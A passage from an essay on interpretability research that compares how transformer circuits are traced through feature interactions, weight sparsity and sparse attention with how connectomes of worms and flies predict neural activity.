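Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part by expanding the attention score. If $v_p$ are the directions of the features active at the attending position $i$ and $v_q$ those at the attended position $j$, the score is

$$s_{ij}=\sum_{p,q}a_p\,a_q\,\big(v_p^\top W_{QK}\,v_q\big)+\text{bias and error terms}.$$

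This is the same expansion that shows Q- and K-composition between heads, but with features in place of the heads' outputs. For example, a pair of features with activations of 2 and 3 and a weight of 0.5 between them adds 3 to the attention score. If 100 features are active at each of the two positions, there are 10,000 such pairs for every head.

Kamath and colleagues also wanted to know which heads carry each edge, but the number of routes grows exponentially with the distance between two features. For these graphs, they therefore replaced transcoders with a sparse dictionary trained on the residual stream at every layer. They drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head in sequence. The drawback is that effects that pass through an MLP block are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt being studied.

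In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads combined a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. This could not have been predicted from the textbook account of induction, in which heads match identical tokens. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped continuing with "Sally" and suggested typical names for aunts. They had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads to do this. When they froze the attention of the other heads, fewer than half as many changes were enough, so the other heads had probably been compensating. With "Aunt Mary Sue", a second search ran in parallel, matching "Mary" to the token that had followed it earlier.

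On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to a feature that marks correct answers. When Kamath and colleagues moved this feature from option B to another option, the model's answer changed to that option. They could not establish how the model had computed which answer was correct, because error terms obscured that step.

In their analysis of yes-or-no questions, the model was asked whether a banana is yellow. It used one set of heads that attend when two properties fit together and another set that attend when they clash. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the queries of these heads made the model answer "No". The difference between the two sets was visible in the stored weights, regardless of the choice of features, because the eigenvalues of the QK matrices were mostly positive in the first set and mostly negative in the second. The same heads also seemed to distinguish correct from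 incorrect sums.

A complete explanation would also have to account for how tokens compete in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores for every token but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Other researchers look for the relevant directions in the heads. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that the model writes at some tokens and that determine where heads attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes a way to divide the shared query-key space into a few interpretable parts.

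### Training a model with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features. They trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that the model's own neurons and residual stream coordinates could serve as nodes.

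After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually during the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also set all but the largest quarter of the activations to zero at various points in the model. Most of the models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, and all learned to predict Python code.

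The nodes in these models are single neurons, single channels of an attention head, and individual coordinates of the stream as a layer reads or writes them. An edge is a non-zero stored weight, so it connects a neuron to the stream rather than to another neuron. Virtual weights still exist, but few can be non-zero. Suppose one neuron writes to four of the 2,048 coordinates and another reads from four. If training had placed these weights at random, the two neurons would share a coordinate less than 1 per cent of the time, and their virtual weight would otherwise be exactly zero.

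In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, the paper's first author, describes this as a straightforward way to be sure that interactions are sparse and free of interference weights. The claim about interference weights seems too strong, because Gao and colleagues report that the model still spreads some concepts over several nodes that are also used for other tasks, so some unwanted interactions probably remain.

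### Task circuits in sparse models

To measure the effect on circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while reaching a fixed level of performance, and they held every deleted node at its average activation. At the same level of performance, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code.

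The clearest circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron becomes active at either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key, so the final token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's output as its value, and so copies the type of mark to the final position, where it determines the prediction.

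The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this mechanism by following the weights, without knowing the task. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts nested brackets and whose six main channels have 283 edges. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* presents an automated pipeline, based on language models, for testing whether individual weights make sense across all the training text.

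The bracket circuit also led to a successful prediction. One head measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. Two brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.025 over 80. If the model works this way, it should fail to recognise nesting in long lists. The sparse model did fail on them, even with all its nodes in place, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made the sparse model treat a flat list as nested.

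In a post with the same title as the paper, Gao, writing as leogao, contrasted these circuits with explanations that apply to one input at a time. A stored weight stays the same for every prompt, unlike an edge in an attribution graph. But the circuit containing that weight depends on the task, because the researchers chose the circuit's nodes by their effect on examples of that task.

### The cost in capability

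For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Sparse models still need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros reduce the computation only slightly.

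Gao and colleagues have not scaled beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They think training leading models this way is infeasible, and expect the method to be more useful for building smaller models to study. Complex behaviour may also produce circuits too large to understand, even if each neuron has few connections.

### Removing attention links after training

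Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, avoided much of this cost by starting with models that had already been trained. They reduced the number of links between tokens rather than the number of weights. Each head gets a gate for every pair of positions, which is either open or closed:

$$G_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\big),$$

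where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the head's query and key and $\sigma$ turns their product into a probability. The head computes its attention pattern as usual and then multiplies it by the gates. Ordinary attention has to add up to one, but a gated head can attend to nothing at all.

Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a target $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta\sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|G_l|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CE}\le\tau ,$$

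where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $|G_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, and CE is the loss on the next token. The training procedure penalises open gates more heavily when the loss is below the target and less heavily when it is above.

GPT-2 small kept 0.22 per cent of its attention links, and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44 per cent. A GPT-2 head reading 64 tokens, the length used here, has 2,080 permitted links, so 0.22 per cent would be about five. The target losses were slightly higher than the original ones, at 3.50 nats compared with 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 compared with 2.25 for OLMo, although Draye and colleagues say that the models kept their original performance.

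They then looked for circuits by patching, keeping enough components to account for at least 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. In the best cases, the modified models needed four times fewer heads and 100 times fewer edges between components. For each model, the researchers used whichever of two methods of removing components gave the smaller circuit. Sparse attention also made attribution graphs easier to read, because fewer heads contributed to each edge.

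### Whether the original model works the same way

A substitute can give the right outputs without following the same steps, and cross-layer transcoders have a built-in reason to do so. Their training penalises each active feature by an amount proportional to

$$\tanh\big(c\,\lVert W\rVert\,a\big),$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation, $W$ lists everything it writes in all layers, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose the original model detects something in one layer and uses the result to compute something else in the next. If each step has its own feature and $c\lVert W\rVert a$ is 1 for both, the penalty is 2 × 0.76 = 1.52. A single feature in the first layer could write both results. The length of $W$ would then grow by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and the penalty would be tanh(1.41), or 0.89. Training therefore favours the single feature whenever the second step reliably follows from the first,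 and the graph shows two parallel effects where the original has a chain.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated this problem in a small logical network with a known circuit. The transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed the risk in the Copenhagen example, where single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another from layer to layer, but the cross-layer graph did not. They acknowledge that even a substitute with no error on its training data might compute something different on unusual inputs. They hope to reduce the problem by training on varied text and by matching every layer rather than only the final output. Otherwise, they rely on testing each mechanism in the original model.

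A trained substitute might also be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with its own MLP neurons as with learned features, and they trace circuits directly between neurons. This removes the risk that a substitute computes its outputs differently from the original model, although single neurons can still be hard to interpret.

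For weight-sparse models, one dispute is whether the small circuits describe even the sparse model itself. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated the main results and argued that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. This mismatch is possible because Gao and colleagues optimize their mask for performance on the task, not agreement with the full model, so it can select nodes that can do the task together but normally do something else.

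Gao and colleagues had already accepted part of this criticism. They wrote that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs instead of holding them at their average. They argue that averages are still a reasonable choice, because an unnatural state should usually harm performance and make circuits look larger, not smaller. When they removed the circuit's nodes from the full model, the model's performance collapsed. This is good evidence that the nodes matter, but it does not show that they interact as the diagram suggests. The bracket circuit's predictions are more convincing, because they came true in the complete model.

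It is harder to show that a dense model works the same way. Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other before every attention and MLP block. They also trained for correct output when a run started in one model and switched to the other partway through. They then took the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect.

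The dense model's later layers therefore respond to the directions identified using the bridges. This does not show that the dense model computes these signals through the same connections as the sparse model, and the researchers call the results preliminary. Their other evidence is also indirect. Sparse and dense models do poorly at predicting the same tokens, and both fail on long nested lists, but models with different mechanisms could share these weaknesses.

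The sparse-attention models are more closely related to their originals because they started from the same weights. Draye and colleagues found that training was more stable when it penalised differences from the original model's predictions. They suggest that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant. Their results show that a model can do almost as well with very few links, but the remaining heads may have taken over work that the original spread across many heads. To find out, researchers would have to remove the same links from the original model without further training.

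## Evidence from nervous systems, and the comparison with synapses

Neuroscientists can seldom predict a real cell's activity from its synapses as easily as in the three-cell example, so it would be unfair to expect this of transformers before checking how well wiring explains activity in animals. Roundworms and fruit flies offer the best test, because researchers have mapped most of the synapses in their brains and can compare these maps, called connectomes, with experimental results.

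### Three kinds of connectivity

*Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity* defines structural connectivity as the measured anatomical connections between neural elements. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* defines functional connectivity as the statistical dependence between two neural systems, and effective connectivity as the influence one exerts over the other.

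If neuron Z excites both X and Y, and no route leads from X to Y, then X and Y will tend to be active together, so they have functional connectivity. Stimulating X doesn't affect Y, so X has no effective connectivity with Y. *Functional connectivity in in vitro neuronal assemblies* describes functional connections as a subset of structural ones, but neurons with a shared input can be an exception.

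One neuron may also influence another by several routes at once, so researchers measuring effective connectivity have to specify whether they are measuring only the direct connection or every route.

### Wiring and measured signals in the worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 188 neurons in its head, and its connectome is the most mature of any animal's. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between these neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons became active under a pulse of light and contained a fluorescent marker of activity. In 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the responses of the others. This gave them data on 23,433 ordered pairs, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

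A pair counted as connected if the second neuron responded reliably to the first, and as non-connected if there was reliable evidence that it did not. The remaining pairs were undecided. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, counted as connected, and 11 per cent of these connections were inhibitory. Randi and colleagues call them functional connections, but explain that they are effective connections, which include every route through the network.

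The wiring only roughly predicted these results. Directly wired neurons were more likely to be connected in this sense than neurons several steps apart, but a large fraction of directly wired pairs counted as non-connected. The shortest wired route between connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps.

Randi and colleagues also simulated the network, taking connection strengths from the connectome and their signs from gene expression. Signals could travel by every available route. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, though, $R^2$ was below zero, which is worse than predicting the average response every time. Fitting the strength and sign of every existing connection to the measurements improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

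One reason is that neurons also communicate outside synapses. They can release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that diffuse between cells and act on neurons with the right receptors. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts this kind of release. In the mutants, a smaller share of neuron pairs was connected, and responses matched the wiring somewhat better.

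The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. In normal worms all three responded strongly, and in the mutants their responses were weak or absent. All three types also have receptors for peptides that RID produces. A search of the whole data set found 53 pairs of neurons that were connected in normal worms and non-connected in the mutants. These pairs are candidates for purely extrasynaptic signalling. They make up about 4 per cent of the connected pairs, which probably underestimates how common extrasynaptic signalling is, because the search misses pairs that also communicate by other routes.

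The experiment was limited because the worms were immobilized, and their genetic modifications had already made them much less active than normal worms. The simulation might also have used the wrong timescales or nonlinear functions, although that would not explain why so many directly wired neurons failed to respond. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* also found that groups of neurons in the measured atlas differed from the groups in its own wiring-based simulation, but the atlas and the simulation did not include exactly the same neurons.

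Randi and colleagues then tried to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts predicted this poorly. The simulation, which adds assumptions about how neurons respond, did better, and the measured responses did best. In this animal, effective connectivity therefore predicted functional connectivity better than structural connectivity did.

### Predicting activity from wiring in the fly

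Results in the fruit fly are more encouraging. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) describes a model of the fly's motion-detecting pathways, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome determined which neurons connected and how many synapses they shared, and gene expression determined the sign of each connection. Neurons of the same type had the same properties, and connections between the same two types had the same strength per synapse, which left 734 unknown parameters. The researchers adjusted these by training the model to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity.

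They trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some cells respond mainly when light increases and others when it decreases. The median prediction of the ten versions was right for all 32 cell types whose preference researchers had established. The versions also predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect the direction of motion and that the cells feeding into them do not.

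The wiring alone did not determine all of this. With the correct wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, the model still predicted preferences for light or dark well, but it predicted preferred directions of motion poorly. Even after training, the 50 versions of the model, which all had the same wiring, differed in their treatment of T4c, a cell that prefers upward motion. In one group of versions it preferred upward motion, in another downward motion, and in the third it had no preference. The groups' average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct group performed only slightly better than the others.

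In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled the fly's central brain without any training. Each of the model's 127,400 neurons adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on its number of synapses, and its sign depends on the predicted neurotransmitter. A single free parameter sets the effect of one synapse. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons reliably activated a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations.

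Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiments. Most of these predictions came from one test, in which the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the other 95, 4 caused at least some extension. The model was therefore right about 101 types, or 95 per cent, but always predicting no extension would have been right about 92, or 87 per cent. The model's accuracy on the predictions outside this test was 84 per cent.

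The model also predicted that a class of taste neurons labelled Ir94e would inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions. Researchers had previously suggested that these neurons attract flies to low levels of salt.

Another result resembles the transformer example in which a third component cancels a direct connection. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, JO-CE and JO-F, connect to a cell called aBN1 with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. Judging by these counts, both groups should activate aBN1, but the model predicted that only JO-CE would do so strongly, and recordings confirmed this. In the model, JO-F also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1, and silencing those three lets JO-F activate it. Nobody has yet tested this explanation in a fly. If it is right, a substantial direct connection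 in a brain can also have little net effect because other routes counteract it.

The model assumes that neurons are silent until something excites them, so it cannot represent a cell that works by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. It also made wrong predictions about a cell that seems to depend on neuropeptides. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) uses the fly's wiring to predict that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes, and offers this as a hypothesis for experiments to test.

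The worm and fly results conflict less than they might seem to, because the two studies tested different things. Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses across thousands of pairs of neurons, while Shiu and colleagues mostly tested yes-or-no predictions about two well-studied behaviours. Wiring can predict which cells matter for a behaviour without predicting how strongly one cell affects another.

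### Sparse wiring and known strengths

Lappalainen and colleagues also investigated why their method worked. They built artificial networks that classified handwritten digits, and treated them as brains whose wiring a researcher had measured. They then trained a second network with the same wiring on the same task and compared the activity of matching neurons. The median correlation fell from 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed to 0.38 when 80 per cent did. But when they also used noisy estimates of the connections' strengths, it stayed above 0.9 however dense the wiring was.

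A Sherringtonian explanation seems to need wiring sparse enough to rule out some possibilities, and this result bears on that requirement. A transformer's components are very densely connected, but the stored matrices give the connection strengths exactly. If the result carries over to transformers, a network's activity can be predicted despite dense connections, though it is still hard to explain in terms of a few of them. The digit networks had ordinary weights between neurons, so the result is not evidence about virtual weights between features, and many of these virtual weights have no useful function.

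### Separating wiring from causal effect

A connectome shows where neurons can affect one another through synapses, but not how strongly they do. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure these strengths, and called the complete set of direct effects the effectome. So far, they have tested the method only in simulations.

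In their experiment, a laser stimulates neuron X at random and researchers record X and another neuron, Y. Let $L_t$ be the laser's power at time $t$, with a variance of 1, and let $\alpha$ be its effect on X. If $\beta$ is the direct effect of X on Y one time step later, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_t,L_t)=\alpha,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(Y_{t+1},L_t)=\alpha\beta,\qquad \beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y_{t+1},L_t)}{\mathrm{Cov}(X_t,L_t)} .$$

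For example, if one unit of laser power raises X by 0.5 and then raises Y by 1, the estimated effect of X on Y is 1 / 0.5 = 2. An unseen neuron Z that drives both X and Y may make them rise and fall together, but Z's activity is unrelated to the randomized laser, so it does not bias the estimate.

The fly has too many pairs of neurons to measure in this way without other information, so Pospisil and colleagues used the connectome as a starting assumption. Their estimate of a direct effect starts near zero if the pair has no synapses, and otherwise near a value proportional to the number of synapses. In simulation, this made the total error at least ten times smaller for the same amount of data. Most of the improvement came from pairs without synapses, because only about 0.01 per cent of pairs in the fly brain have any. The connectome was therefore most useful for ruling out direct effects,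 although signalling outside synapses makes even this less certain.

For wired pairs, the number of synapses is a less reliable guide to one neuron's effect on the other. In a more realistic simulation, the method recovered how a small change in one neuron's voltage affected each of the others, and this effect varied with the state of the network. Pospisil and colleagues showed that these effects are proportional to signed synapse counts only under narrow conditions. Randi and colleagues likewise found that responses in most pairs varied from trial to trial, sometimes in sign.

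Synapses also vary in their effects, so transformers are therefore no worse than brains in this respect when a fixed virtual weight affects different texts differently. But researchers know every weight and nonlinear function in a transformer, so they have less excuse for leaving those differences unexplained.

### Connections over several hops

Connectomics researchers also multiply connection matrices to find indirect effects. If $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, the total strength of all two-step routes is

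$$(W^2)_{ij}=\sum_k W_{ik}W_{kj}.$$

For example, suppose neuron A excites B with weight 0.5 and C with weight 1. If B connects to D with weight 2 and C connects to D with weight −1, the two-step connection from A to D is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Pospisil and colleagues use the same operation to compute the effect of an initial pattern of activity $r$ after $n$ steps as $W^n r$.

Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, add up routes of every length with a formula called the resolvent:

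$$(I-\gamma W)^{-1}=I+\gamma W+\gamma^2W^2+\gamma^3W^3+\cdots .$$

The number $\gamma$ reduces the contribution of longer routes. It must be small enough for the sum to converge, because a signal in a recurrent network can go around the same loop indefinitely.

Path expansion can take the same form. Consider a transformer's linear components with attention and normalization held fixed. Let $a$ list their activations, $s$ what they receive directly from the embedding, and $V$ the virtual weights between them, including any attention weights. Then

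$$a=s+Va,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=(I-V)^{-1}s=s+Vs+V^2s+\cdots .$$

This is a rearrangement of the expansion, and none of the neuroscience papers states it. The sum ends by itself, because a transformer's signals only move forward through the layers. In the earlier example of cancellation, with the sender, middle component and receiver in that order,

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\2.5&-2.5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad V^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\-2.5&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad V^3=0 .$$

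The bottom-left entries give the direct connection from sender to receiver, 2.5, and the two-step connection, −2.5, which add up to 0.

The operation is the same in both fields, but the timing differs. In the model of Pospisil and colleagues, each hop takes one time step, so the direct signal would arrive before the indirect one. The two would cancel only if the receiver added up its inputs over time. In a transformer, both signals are already in the residual stream when the receiver reads it.

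Sharma and colleagues tested the resolvent on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Each network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs. In the simplest task, it received noisy inputs in four groups over five time steps and had to average each group. Across ten networks, the sum of the routes from inputs to outputs had an average correlation of 0.99 with the ideal solution, compared with 0.24 for the weights between hidden units. On a task that required multiplication, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.03.

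They then gave the networks a real signal only on alternate time steps. A signal that arrives two steps before the end has to pass through the hidden weights twice, so its route has four hops. As expected, the four groups showed clearly in routes with an even number of hops and only weakly in routes with an odd number.

The comparison with the hidden weights is less impressive than the figures make it look. Reordering the hidden units, along with their connections, rearranges the hidden weight matrix without changing the network's behaviour, so there was little reason to expect that matrix to resemble the ideal map from inputs to outputs. In a linear network, the product of the matrices along each route is exactly the effect of an input at that time on the output, so a result close to the ideal solution was to be expected. The experiment does confirm that multiplying weights along routes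 is useful.

Sharma and colleagues suggest in their discussion that this approach could reconcile the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views, because local connections produce distributed patterns of routing as their effects accumulate over many hops. They propose this only briefly and did not test it. The proposal also seems to change the question, since many parallel routes still form a circuit, while the Hopfieldian view concerns spaces of population activity. Deriving such a space from the weights would not settle whether the weights or the space should come first in an explanation.

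One of Sharma and colleagues' examples could support either the Sherringtonian or the Hopfieldian view. Two networks with different direct connections can have identical two-hop connections. A Sherringtonian could describe both networks by their two-hop connections, while a Hopfieldian could conclude that the details of the wiring are secondary. Sharma and colleagues leave transformers for future work because researchers would first have to choose the nodes and edges.

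### Can there be a connection without a wire?

The argument for treating a virtual weight as a connection starts from the algorithmic form of the Sherringtonian view, which can leave out what the nodes and connections are made of. We can reasonably infer from this that a transformer's connections don't have to be physical wires or separately stored numbers.

Some support from biology comes from the worm *C. elegans*, in which the neuron RID affects the neuron URX although no synapse joins them directly. Randi and colleagues propose that in such cases peptides play a similar role to ordinary neurotransmitters. If neuroscientists accept this as a connection, they already accept that two neurons can be connected without a direct synapse.

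Peptide signalling also resembles the residual stream in how it works. RID releases peptides into a shared fluid, and only cells with matching receptors respond, much as only components that read in the right direction respond to a vector in the stream. But peptides spread by diffusion, which Randi and colleagues think may suit the worm's small size especially well, whereas a vector in the stream can pass through any number of layers without weakening, apart from normalization.

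This argument answers only the objection that virtual weights have no physical wire. A connection in a Sherringtonian explanation must also help predict what the receiver does, and virtual weights do this much better in some cases than in others.

### Every component can reach every later one

One objection is that a transformer's wiring permits every forward connection, whereas almost no pairs of neurons in the fly brain share a synapse. The obvious biological parallel to the transformer's wiring is diffuse signalling, because a peptide can reach many cells and their receptors determine which ones respond.

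Extrasynaptic signalling in the worm is only a limited parallel to communication through the residual stream. Candidates for purely extrasynaptic signalling were a small minority of the worm's measured connections, though the true number may be higher, whereas every connection between components in a transformer runs through the stream. A neuron that lacks the receptor for a peptide cannot respond to it, but two directions in a crowded stream usually overlap at least slightly.

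The contrast is weaker over several hops, because short chains of synapses link almost any two neurons in the fly brain, according to studies cited by Pospisil and colleagues. Their own analysis of the connectome suggests that activity nevertheless tends to stay within fairly small groups of neurons. On average, about 50 neurons accounted for 75 per cent of each of the ten strongest patterns of activity. Evidence that a few attention heads account for most of a narrow behaviour suggests something similar for transformers, but researchers have to establish this separately for each behaviour, whereas the absence of a synapse does not depend on what the fly is doing.

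### Attention sets new routes for each input

The clearest difference from a wiring diagram seems to be that attention patterns change with every input. But brains can also change which connections matter without growing new ones. Randi and colleagues give the examples of plasticity in a fly's sense of direction and neuromodulation in a crab's stomach circuits, which strengthen or select some connections from a larger set of possible ones. Neuromodulators are chemicals that alter how neurons or synapses respond. In short-term plasticity, a synapse's own recent activity temporarily strengthens or weakens it.

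An attention head resembles a synapse under neuromodulation in one respect. Its OV matrix is fixed while its attention pattern varies, so the lasting strength of a connection is separate from its current use.

The parallel is only approximate. Neuromodulation often affects many connections together, and its better-known effects last longer than those of ordinary synaptic signals. Short-term plasticity at a synapse depends on that synapse's recent activity. Unlike any process in the worm and fly studies, an attention head compares the contents of two positions and can immediately give each pair a different weight, even if it has never linked those positions before.

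Synapses and attention also differ in what they connect. The same heads and MLP blocks operate at every token position, so attention links copies of the same components. The fly's visual system comes closer to this than most circuits, because it repeats many cell types across hundreds of columns. In Lappalainen and colleagues' model, the connections between cells depend on the cells' types and relative positions. But those connections stay the same whatever the fly sees, whereas attention varies with the input and can link positions at any distance.

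### Virtual weights share parameters

Synapses are separate structures, so learning can in principle change one without changing the others, which is not generally possible with virtual weights. The connections in Lappalainen and colleagues' fly model also share parameters, but the resemblance to virtual weights is superficial because the researchers introduced the sharing to simplify the model. A real fly's synapses can differ from one another even when they join the same types of cell.

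Peptide signalling is a better parallel. In a simplified model, the effect of one cell on another is the amount of peptide the first releases multiplied by the second's sensitivity to it. If two senders release amounts 1 and 2, and two receivers have sensitivities 3 and 4, the four effects are 3, 4, 6 and 8. Doubling the first receiver's sensitivity doubles the effects of both senders on it. With several peptides, the effects add up, and the matrix of effects has a rank no higher than the number of peptides. This model has the same structure as virtual weights in a narrow residual stream.

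This evidence suggests that virtual weights resemble the worm's peptide connections, which are less common than synapses, rather than the synapses themselves. A brain with both kinds of connection can adjust a synapse between two cells without changing how either cell responds to peptides. In a transformer, blocks can affect one another only through the shared residual stream.

Removing one connection at a time is difficult in animals. Randi and colleagues stimulated whole neurons, and Shiu and colleagues activated or silenced types of neuron. These experiments resemble patching a component more than patching an edge. Transformer researchers can block a single edge and leave the sender's other connections intact, which gives them more direct evidence about individual connections than these animal studies provide.

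### Matching each part with its counterpart

The comparison is clearer when each concept from transformer research has its own counterpart. The pairings in this table are inferences, except for the definitions of the three kinds of connectivity.

| In a transformer | Closest counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | Direct connection between two neurons | All forward edges are permitted, but most neurons have no synapse with one another |
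| Path | Chain of synapses | Attention changes the strength of a path from text to text |
| Virtual weight | Structural connectivity | It comes from matrices that other connections also use |
| Correlation between activations | Functional connectivity | Little difference in principle |
| Effect of patching an edge | Direct effective connectivity, as in the fly effectome | A patch usually makes a large change based on another prompt, while the effectome describes small changes |
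| Effect of patching a component | Total effective connectivity, as in the worm atlas | A patch replaces normal activity, while the worm experiment added activity |

Distinguishing direct from total effects keeps researchers in both fields from concluding that a direct connection is absent when they measure no total effect. Two directly wired neurons in the worm may count as non-connected because other routes cancel the signal, and patching a whole transformer component may have no effect even when one of its edges matters. An edge score from attribution patching falls between structural and effective connectivity because it combines a virtual weight with measurements from particular prompts. *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods* similarly treats effective connectivity as structural connectivity plus a model of how each node behaves.

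Alternatively, one could treat each stored weight as a synapse and each coordinate of the residual stream as a relay cell that only adds up its inputs. A virtual weight between two MLP neurons would then be the total strength of all two-step routes between them through the relay cells. This mapping fits the mathematics of connectomics at least as well, since a virtual weight is the product of two matrices. It also explains why virtual weights share parameters, since routes through the same relay cell share synapses.

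In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream's coordinates lack the fixed identities they would need to serve as relay cells. Rotating the stream changes the stored weights but not the virtual weights, so virtual weights are the better counterparts to synaptic connections. In the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, a rotation would destroy the sparsity, so the original coordinates have a special status. In those models, the stored weights are the better counterparts to synapses, and a virtual weight is a short pathway between two neurons.
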